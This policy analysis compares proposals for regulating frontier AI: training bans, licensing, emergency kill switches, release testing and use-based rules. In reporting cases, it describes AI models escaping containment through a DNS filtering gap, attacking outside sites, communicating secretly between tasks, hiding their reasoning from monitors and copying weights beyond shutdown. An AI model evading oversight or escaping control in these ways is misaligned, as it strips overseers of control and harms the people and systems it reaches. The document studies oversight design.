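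The ban would stop anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including for use inside the company. It would therefore cover models that other proposals leave unregulated until the public gets access to them. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign, but the text that Reason quotes makes it grounds for prohibition.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the ban would make existing AI illegal. The sponsors wrote in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which closely matches the first trait on the list. Reason also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and it attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research.

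This is a serious problem for the bill as a licensing scheme, because if the best current models already have a forbidden trait, their developers could not fix the violation by obtaining a charter. The sponsors may expect companies to repair the models, since their summary says the agency would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities". Removal is plausible for a tendency to resist shutdown, but much less so for the ability to speed up AI research, which depends heavily on general skill at programming and reasoning. A company might have to make its model worse at ordinary work to comply.

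#### Penalties and support

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", in which the government dissolves them. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in criminal law usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. A laboratory that had seen its last model speed up research would find it hard to claim that it didn't expect a larger one to do the same. Courts might also have to decide whether the definitions are clear enough for a criminal law.

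Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the bill's supporters. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and people should not gamble on it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

The pause would apply only in the United States. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence elsewhere, and the sponsors also mention export controls. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Their objection follows from the race Scher and colleagues describe, in which Chinese companies would soon catch up if only the United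 States stopped.

### A block on building instead of training

Sanders had taken a different approach in March with the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. Noor reports in the Guardian article *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors wanted time to create strong federal rules.

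The bill covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. If an H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 20 megawatts can power roughly 14,000 of them. At 40% of their peak speed, they would complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three weeks.

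Under the bill, companies could keep training frontier models in existing data centres. The bill would limit how fast computing capacity grows, and even that limit would weaken as developers found ways to train with less computation. Its advantage is that inspectors can see a building site much more easily than a training run.

To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that expressly lifted it and met the bill's conditions. The laws would have to require government review of AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the economic gains, prevent new data centres from raising household electricity bills or harming the environment, and give nearby communities the power to reject them. None of these conditions requires approval before training. A developer could therefore carry out a dangerous training run in an existing data centre without any federal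 check, even though a company with a safe model could not build a new one.

The Secretary of Energy could demand documents, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no prison terms or fines. The companies' data on matters such as water, energy, noise and wages would appear in quarterly public reports. These reports would not have to list the models trained at a site, so they would be of little use to an authority that later wanted to approve training.

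The bill would ban US exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. This would put more pressure on other governments than a promise to negotiate. It would also cut off allies that regulate AI differently, and some of them might then buy Chinese chips.

### One licence or several

An authority that issues a single licence before training has to make its whole decision when it knows least about the model. Several licences let it learn as the project goes on, but the developer may spend a large sum and then be unable to use the result.

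American nuclear power shows the risk of refusing approval after construction. Utilities traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never sold electricity commercially, because the local authorities concluded that residents could not evacuate safely. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission created a combined licence that settles most questions before construction.

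AI developers would probably like the same certainty, but a reactor's designers can calculate most of its behaviour before anyone builds it. If a model's behaviour is much harder to predict, a combined licence would give the company certainty by taking a useful decision away from the regulator. Separate licences, like ControlAI's, would suit such models better. They work only if the regulator is prepared to refuse the later ones, and a company that has already paid for training will press hard for approval.

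### Licensing the developer or the run

A company licence lets the authority examine things that change slowly, such as security, management and past conduct. The company can then start projects without applying each time, and it has a reason to behave well because it could lose the licence for all of them. But a good record with smaller models may be weak evidence about a much larger model or one trained by a new method.

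Licensing each training run targets the project that creates the danger, but it can produce too many applications to manage. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization, a developer can complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, or around 125 a year. Even a very efficient regulator could not study all of those closely. Because the Sanders–Casar bill sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, this is a practical argument for its company charter. An authority that examined each run would need a higher threshold.

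The regulator could also license a class of runs. A chartered company might be allowed to train any number of models up to a stated size with familiar methods, but need a new licence for a larger run or an unfamiliar method. The regulator would then spend its time on the models least like any already tested. Developers would have an incentive to present new methods as familiar ones, so the scheme would still need inspections.

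### If the regulator does not answer

A deadline has little effect unless the law attaches a consequence to missing it. Under the EU's merger rules, companies may treat a proposed merger as approved if the European Commission does not decide in time. The US Food and Drug Administration also has target dates for decisions on new drugs, but a drug stays off the market if the agency misses one.

Automatic approval protects applicants from a slow or hostile office, but it can let dangerous training runs through without a full review when the office is busiest. Companies could exploit this by sending many long applications at once. Without automatic approval, the applicant, not the regulator, bears the cost of delays. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, though the company could reduce that loss by using the chips to run existing models.

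Courts and legislators can press a slow agency to decide without approving a run that nobody has reviewed. American courts can already order a federal agency to act when it delays unreasonably, though a lawsuit may take longer than the review. A law could also require the agency to explain each extension in writing or refer late cases to a second panel. These measures would be most useful for smaller runs, where a mistaken approval is less dangerous.

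This problem is larger for the Sanders–Casar pause, which lasts until an entire department is ready. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after its founding law passed in November 2002, but the government assembled it mostly from existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit scarce specialists, many of whom earn far more in industry. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it early by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules. Donald Trump has repeatedly opposed what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, so the department's first leaders might be unenthusiastic about their task.

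### Where the bills stand and what the public wants

Neither of Sanders' bills had become law by December 2026. The data centre bill, S. 4214, went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and a congressional tracker showed no further action by June. Cappelletti said the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

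Casar is already promoting a smaller bill for the next Congress. It would target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and Casar thinks it might attract Republicans. Reason notes that the existing bill uses the term only once and never defines it. A narrower bill would need a definition that distinguishes a model designing its successor from a programmer using AI to write code, and leading laboratories now do a lot of both.

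The public favours restrictions more than Congress does. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found that 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, the main reason Trump gives for not slowing down.

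CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That result fits a licensing system better than it fits the MIRI draft, but it would also fit compulsory tests before release.

Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) is the most direct evidence of public support for the Sanders–Casar bill. The progressive news site published the 68% figure on 10 September, almost two weeks before the sponsors introduced the text, so voters were responding to the general idea of a pause and a ban and could not have weighed the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or the list of forbidden traits. Support could fall if opponents persuaded voters that the bill would take away AI tools they already use.

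## The case for an emergency stop held in reserve

The Sanders–Casar bill would halt every large American training run before anyone had found a fault in it. Two months before that bill reached Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. Their bill would instead let companies keep training and selling AI, but they would have to be able to switch it off, and the federal government could order them to do so after a serious incident. Moran, quoted in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), thinks AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should".

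People can favor holding an emergency stop in reserve without thinking AI is safe. Anthropic has argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki map OpenAI’s “third phase” and IPO-day priorities*. Governments and companies would have to prepare that option in advance, and might never use it.

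### Why wait for evidence

An official who reviews a training run in advance can read only the plan. Once training starts, engineers can watch what the model does, and some of it will surprise them. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model was working on a question in an environment that the company meant to keep offline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes how the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to consult an outside chatbot. An official reviewing the plan beforehand would have read that the environment was offline and might well have approved the plan.

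A supporter of prior approval could answer that the official should have made OpenAI attack its own defences first. That is fair, since the weakness was in the site and a tester could have found it before training. The answer works less well for dangers that come from the model's abilities, which nobody can test until the model has them.

An emergency stop also costs less than mandatory approval when few runs have to halt. Suppose 50 training runs each use 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour. If the chips sit idle for 60 days while each run awaits approval, the delay costs $288 million a run, or $14.4 billion in all. If training can start without approval and one run has to halt for 60 days, the total is $288 million, an average of about $6 million across the 50 runs.

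The saving of roughly $282 million a run has to cover the risk that a stop comes too late. Let *m* be the extra chance of catastrophe per run from relying on a stop instead of a block, and *H* the damage. On cost alone, the stop is the better choice if

*m* × *H* < $282 million.

For a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, *m* must be below about 1 in 35,000. The inputs are illustrative, and the limit would be lower still if the developer earned money from its chips during the wait. The case for an emergency stop therefore depends on the stop being very reliable, or on most runs being far from dangerous.

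An emergency stop should also be easier to agree on. A government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely can promise to act on clear evidence of danger, because it doesn't expect to have to. In September, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that President Trump had agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He would be unlikely to accept a treaty that began by stopping American training, but he might accept a joint plan for emergencies. The risk is that the two governments would agree on the wording and discover only during an emergency that they disagree about what counts as one.

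### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917, was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Lieu's draft, dated 13 July, gives the emergency-stop power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.

It applies to a company that meets three conditions. The company must operate an AI system, or a product containing one, whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. It must offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours on an H100, enough for about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% use. That is seven times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar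 bill, and the amount of computing that $100 million buys would grow as prices fell. The Secretary could correct for this in the required yearly update of the definitions.

A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version.

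The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
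- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

The Secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The response would have to be proportionate to the incident. A company that received an order would preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance by audit or inspection, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

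The company could train and use its system until it was ordered to stop. It would then have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail and the system would stay off. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

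Under the draft, the Secretary can issue an order only after an incident, not merely because a system has a dangerous ability. Concealment or an attempt to resist shutdown would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Some descriptions make the power sound broader. Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), refers to ordering a slowdown or shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) similarly describes authority over models that the government deems too dangerous.

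### Whether the Act reaches models in training

The draft does not mention training. Its most natural reading is that the emergency power applies when a deployed model causes harm, which is how Tom's Hardware interprets it in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

A government lawyer could argue for a wider reading of the bill. The bill covers a company because of a product it sells, but the shutdown duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which might include a second model the company is still developing. Shutting down that model could then mean ending its training. The company would reply that the bill covers systems already "developed" with $100 million of computing power, and that a half-trained model hasn't been developed yet. Even on the wider reading, a laboratory that trained a frontier model and sold nothing would be outside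 the bill unless the Secretary changed the definitions.

Another difficulty is that the bill doesn't count incidents that happen during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system or provoke bad behaviour, or during "other structured testing". The bill was a response to an OpenAI cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, which TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) calls an "AI testing scare". The draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so if a model breaks out of a test and attacks a real company, the government can argue that the test had ended. But the draft doesn't define other structured testing, so it is unclear whether the Secretary could have issued an order over the Hugging Face attack, though one more sentence in the definitions could fix this.

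### California's order

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26. The order created no power to shut anything down, though it is often called a kill switch order. It gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms and ways to place independent verifiers inside AI laboratories, according to *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026).

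Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers, before training a covered model, to have the ability to carry out a full shutdown, which included stopping the training. It was a clearer example than H.R. 9917 of an emergency stop that applies to unfinished models.

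The agencies' recommendations, published on 18 November, also cover training. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) says the state would use the shutdown power when a company refused to contain a system itself. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and they would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days both now and in the federal bill.

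These are still recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

### Buterin's soft pause

American officials can't halt a training run in another country by fining an American company. In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed a worldwide stop in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025). He would first try making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved too weak, he would add a "soft pause", which could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two while people prepared for more capable AI.

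Every industrial AI machine would contain a secure chip, and the machine would keep running only if the chip received three fresh digital signatures each week. Three international bodies would each supply one signature, and at least one body would have no military ties. Consumer hardware would be exempt. This is an unusual form of chip licensing because the signatures would not name a machine or an owner. The same three signatures would work everywhere, so the bodies could only keep all the machines running or none of them.

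In ordinary times the bodies would sign every week, and developers would train whatever they liked without submitting any plans. The policy is "allowed unless stopped", yet the hardware stops unless permission arrives. The default of the equipment and the default of the policy are separate choices:

| Arrangement | What the machines do if no message arrives | What the authority does in ordinary times |
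|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep running | Leaves companies alone until an incident |
| Buterin's soft pause | Stop when the last signatures expire | Signs every week for everyone |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Keep running, so a company could train illegally | Forbids covered training |
| Expiring licences for approved runs | Stop | Refuses permission except for runs it has approved |

Shared signatures make favouritism difficult, because no government could quietly exempt its own army or a favoured company, as it could under a law that names the machines to shut down. For the same reason, the signatures cannot be used to approve training runs one by one. To stop one company from training something dangerous, the three bodies would have to switch off all its competitors' machines too, along with those of every hospital and bank whose AI ran on industrial hardware.

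The pause would also be slow, since the machines could run for another seven days if evidence of danger appeared just after the week's signatures. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% use could perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the Sanders–Casar threshold. The design suits a danger that builds up over months, but developers would need their own faster controls for a model that was already escaping.

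### What companies have promised, and OpenAI's September pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, an emergency stop that the company itself controlled. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about when such a stop was necessary. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned such run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic replied that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September, after its models had broken out of test environments run by outside partners, Anthropic had suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability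 work, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

OpenAI's response to the DNS escape is the best-documented use of an emergency stop on a model in training. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

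The wider pause, which OpenAI announced on 25 September, lasted from 20 September to 1 October. It covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools, but ChatGPT and the public programming interface kept working. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned to start a new one with more alignment training, even though the existing training already penalised such escapes.

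In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a more reliable stop system. Frontier training now has no live internet access. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a central system can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, and a job ends automatically if monitoring finds that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI also has its strongest models attack the containment. Their findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports.

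The company has also moved partway towards an approval rule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing" any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer that judges its own documentation has much less reason to refuse approval than an outside authority would.

### Whether the stop comes in time

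A dangerous system stays active for the time people take to notice the problem and decide what to do, plus the time the stop takes to work. OpenAI's 35 seconds is a large improvement on two and a half hours, but it shortens only the last of these. The company took nearly two weeks to notice the incident that the Sanders–Casar sponsors cite, and a faster switch would not have helped during that time.

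Dangerous behavior may also become harder to notice. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic scientists, in which that reasoning did not always reflect the model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company knew about this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. If a model learned to hide them anyway, the monitors might miss the most dangerous cases. And if it had already copied its weights to outside computers, halting the original would leave the copies running.

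Defenders of emergency stops can point out that prior approval doesn't remove this problem, because an approver will sometimes allow a run that turns out badly and then need to stop it. A rule that ends a job whenever the model reaches the internet also avoids the delay of deliberation, and a sealed environment gives the model fewer ways to do damage while people are deciding. The damage in September was slight even though the automatic shutdown failed, but that was partly luck, since the model was only looking for an answer to a research question.

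A better design would stop the machines unless they kept receiving a signal to continue. In September the stop command failed and the run continued. If the machines had needed a fresh signal every minute, as those in Buterin's proposal would every week, the run would have ended when the signals stopped. Trains have a similar device, a handle or pedal that applies the brakes if the driver releases it. A company could build this into its own data centres without asking any government to approve its training runs.

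### Who decides that there is enough evidence

An emergency stop is useless if the people who see the warning do nothing. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, highlights an admission in OpenAI's technical report on the summer's events. On several occasions, including one in late May, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating through a message board and decided not to interfere, halt the work or tell senior staff. The team had the evidence almost two months before the company acted, but no rule required anyone to treat it as a reason to stop.

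Clear rules tend to take effect late. A threshold of ten deaths or $100 million of damage is easy to verify, but it is met only after the harm has happened. The AI Kill Switch Act's early triggers are vague. An AI system "pursues" an unintended goal whenever it misunderstands a request, so officials could find covered incidents every day or none all year, depending on how strict they are. The Secretary "may" act on an incident but never has to, so a president who thinks AI fears are overblown could leave the power unused.

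Defenders would answer by proposing triggers that are early and easy to observe, such as unauthorised internet access or a failed shutdown test, and having outsiders with no stake in the run check for them. California's advisers want the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies, so that laboratories can't choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories that hire them. An assigned auditor would feel less of that pressure. But only some warning signs can be reduced to a yes-or-no test, and a model that slowly gets better at persuasion or weapons design may never activate a trigger.

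### The harm a stop can do

Halting a widely used model can hurt people who had nothing to do with the danger. TechRepublic raises this problem for businesses that depend on the model, and these could include a hospital or power company. Officials will therefore hesitate, particularly when the evidence is uncertain, and they will hesitate more as more of the economy comes to rely on a few models. The federal government showed that it can act when it forced two Anthropic models out of public use in June, but halting a model that ran half the country's customer service would be a harder decision.

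The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by requiring officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems or earlier versions. A company that kept last year's model ready could switch customers to it within minutes, provided that model didn't pose the same danger.

Buterin's scheme has no setting milder than a worldwide shutdown, which an accident or sabotage could trigger. Suppose each of the three bodies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to sign in any given week, because of a cyberattack, a legal dispute or a mistake. Over a year, that makes 156 chances to fail and a probability of about 14% that at least one shutdown occurs. A grace period of a few days would lower the risk, but it would delay a deliberate pause by just as long.

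Stopping a training run is much less disruptive, because nobody outside the company depends on an unfinished model. OpenAI kept ChatGPT running throughout its September pause, and developers routinely save checkpoints they can restart from. An emergency power would therefore be easiest to use during training, the stage that H.R. 9917 leaves unclear.

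## The case for regulating release and use instead of training

An emergency stop and a training licence both give somebody authority over an unfinished model. Many lawmakers and researchers would not regulate training. Some want experts to test each finished model before it is released to the public. Others oppose all approval requirements and would instead regulate what people do with AI and strengthen the systems that criminals might attack.

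### Testing the finished model

Once a model exists, evaluators can measure its abilities instead of predicting them. If the results are bad, the developer can add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model, and then have it tested again. A company that disagrees with the decision can challenge specific results in court, whereas a company refused a training licence would have to dispute a forecast.

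A delay before release also leaves less hardware idle than a delay before training. A developer waiting for a training licence may have to leave its chips unused. During a 60-day test of a finished model, the developer can use the same chips to serve existing customers or train another model, though it loses sales of the new model until the test ends.

On the other hand, a company that is refused permission to release a model has already paid to train it. At $2 an hour per H100 and 40% utilization, a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs about $140 million, which the company would have to write off. Aguirre has this financial pressure in mind when he warns against relying on companies to delete dangerous models.

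### American bills for testing and blocking models

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. The bill would require developers of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released such a system without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

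The bill requires developers to take part in the testing programme, but it does not require their models to pass. A company could receive a report that its model was good at helping attackers and release it the next day without breaking this law. The tests are mainly a way to collect evidence for Congress. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements and proposals for monitoring AI hardware, so the bill could lead to training licences later. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

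S. 2938 does not require permission to train. But its definition of a developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the Secretary could argue that the duty to hand over information begins before the model is finished. A company could answer that the bill covers only a system that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that an unfinished run has not reached that figure. In a September 2026 letter, the sponsors asked congressional leaders for a vote, citing "rogue AI agent swarms" that had broken into public websites and concluding that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

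The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require licenses for outside evaluators instead of AI developers. It went to committee in July. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee the evaluators, receive incident reports and write minimum requirements for companies' safety plans. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier version would have overridden state rules on model development for three years but kept state rules on how people use models.

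In September, Senate negotiators considered a stronger power. Their draft would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). The draft would also create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask them to prove that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Developers make many of the relevant design choices during training, so this duty might influence a training run even though the run would not need approval.

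The details were still open, and the senators had not published a text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Maria Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could assist cyberattacks or weapons development. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Senator Ted Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

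#### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill's main test would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

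Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of this kind would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to report it. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the result.

Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department could not block a model by itself. It would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft bill does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

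The draft therefore puts nearly all the burden of proof on the government. This protects developers from officials who want to punish a company for political reasons, a realistic worry for Anthropic after the government forced two of its models out of public use in June. It also makes the power hard to use in time. A department might have good evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon but none that anyone was about to try, and a judge could then decide that the risk was not imminent.

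Hashim also criticises the lack of standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves and might compete to offer the least demanding audit. But he praises the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and the use of AI to automate AI research, which all matter before release. After the backlash, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

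### Duties already in force

The European Union imposes the broadest duties on developers. If a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act requires its developer to test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

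California's SB 53 relies more on publicity. Developers that train models above 10²⁶ FLOP and earn more than $500 million a year must publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, said companies would face monetary penalties for breaking the commitments in their frameworks. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major company to release a compliance plan, and the company praised the law for ensuring that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The state can punish a developer for ignoring its framework, but has little power over a developer whose framework is weak.

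China's 2023 rules require a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator before offering the service to the public. Officials can hold up a filing they dislike, so the process works much like an approval. They are largely concerned with what the service will say, especially about politics, so the system is a poor model for detecting whether an AI could escape its developer's control. But it shows that a large country can require approval before launch and still have a competitive AI industry.

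None of these rules or proposals would require a developer to get approval before starting an ordinary training run, although most affect the training period in some way.

| Rule or proposal | Power over release | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | No release without joining the testing programme | Possible demands for code and data during a run |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | Government could block unsafe models, subject to court challenge | Indirect, through the duty to design safe products |
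| Anthropic's draft | A court could block a model if the risk was imminent | Evaluators would examine company practices; no permission to train |
| EU AI Act | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Notice to the Commission, and records of how the developer trained the model |
| California's SB 53 | None; the developer publishes a report at release | The published framework may cover training |
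| China's filing rules | Service cannot launch until the filing is complete | Rules on training data, including checks of samples by hand |

The Chinese rules exempt a company that develops a model without offering it to the public. S. 2938 has a similar gap, because it defines deployment as giving access to someone "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore use a new model throughout its own offices before anyone had tested it.

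### Why some would regulate only use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton University, rejected licences of any kind in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that the knowledge to build AI models was already widespread and training costs were falling, so a government would need extreme surveillance to stop people from training without a licence. They added that licences would leave fewer companies in the market. If most products then used the same few models, an attacker who found a way to manipulate one model could attack thousands of products.

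Their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues for strengthening defences outside the model. Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a polite email that tells the reader to click on a link. The same request could come from an honest marketer, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish them, such as who will receive the email or where the link leads. An email provider can see the sender and the link, so it is in a better position to stop the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would also strengthen protections against cyberattacks and biological threats. All of these defences would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

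They also expect society to have time to adapt. They think powerful methods spread slowly because hospitals, banks and factories have to redesign their work and make sure a new system is reliable. A company that sold an uncontrollable AI for important tasks would lose customers and face regulators. Ordinary safeguards can also limit the power of a highly capable system, for example by giving it access only to the files it needs.

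Much existing law already applies to harm caused by AI. A fraudster who uses a chatbot is still committing fraud, and medical regulators already examine many AI products for diagnosing patients. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests finding the gaps by having companies and users report harmful incidents. Existing regulators could deal with many of these, and legislators could see where new authority was needed. But the report also recommends using evidence from modelling and testing as well as from past harm, since some damage may be irreversible.

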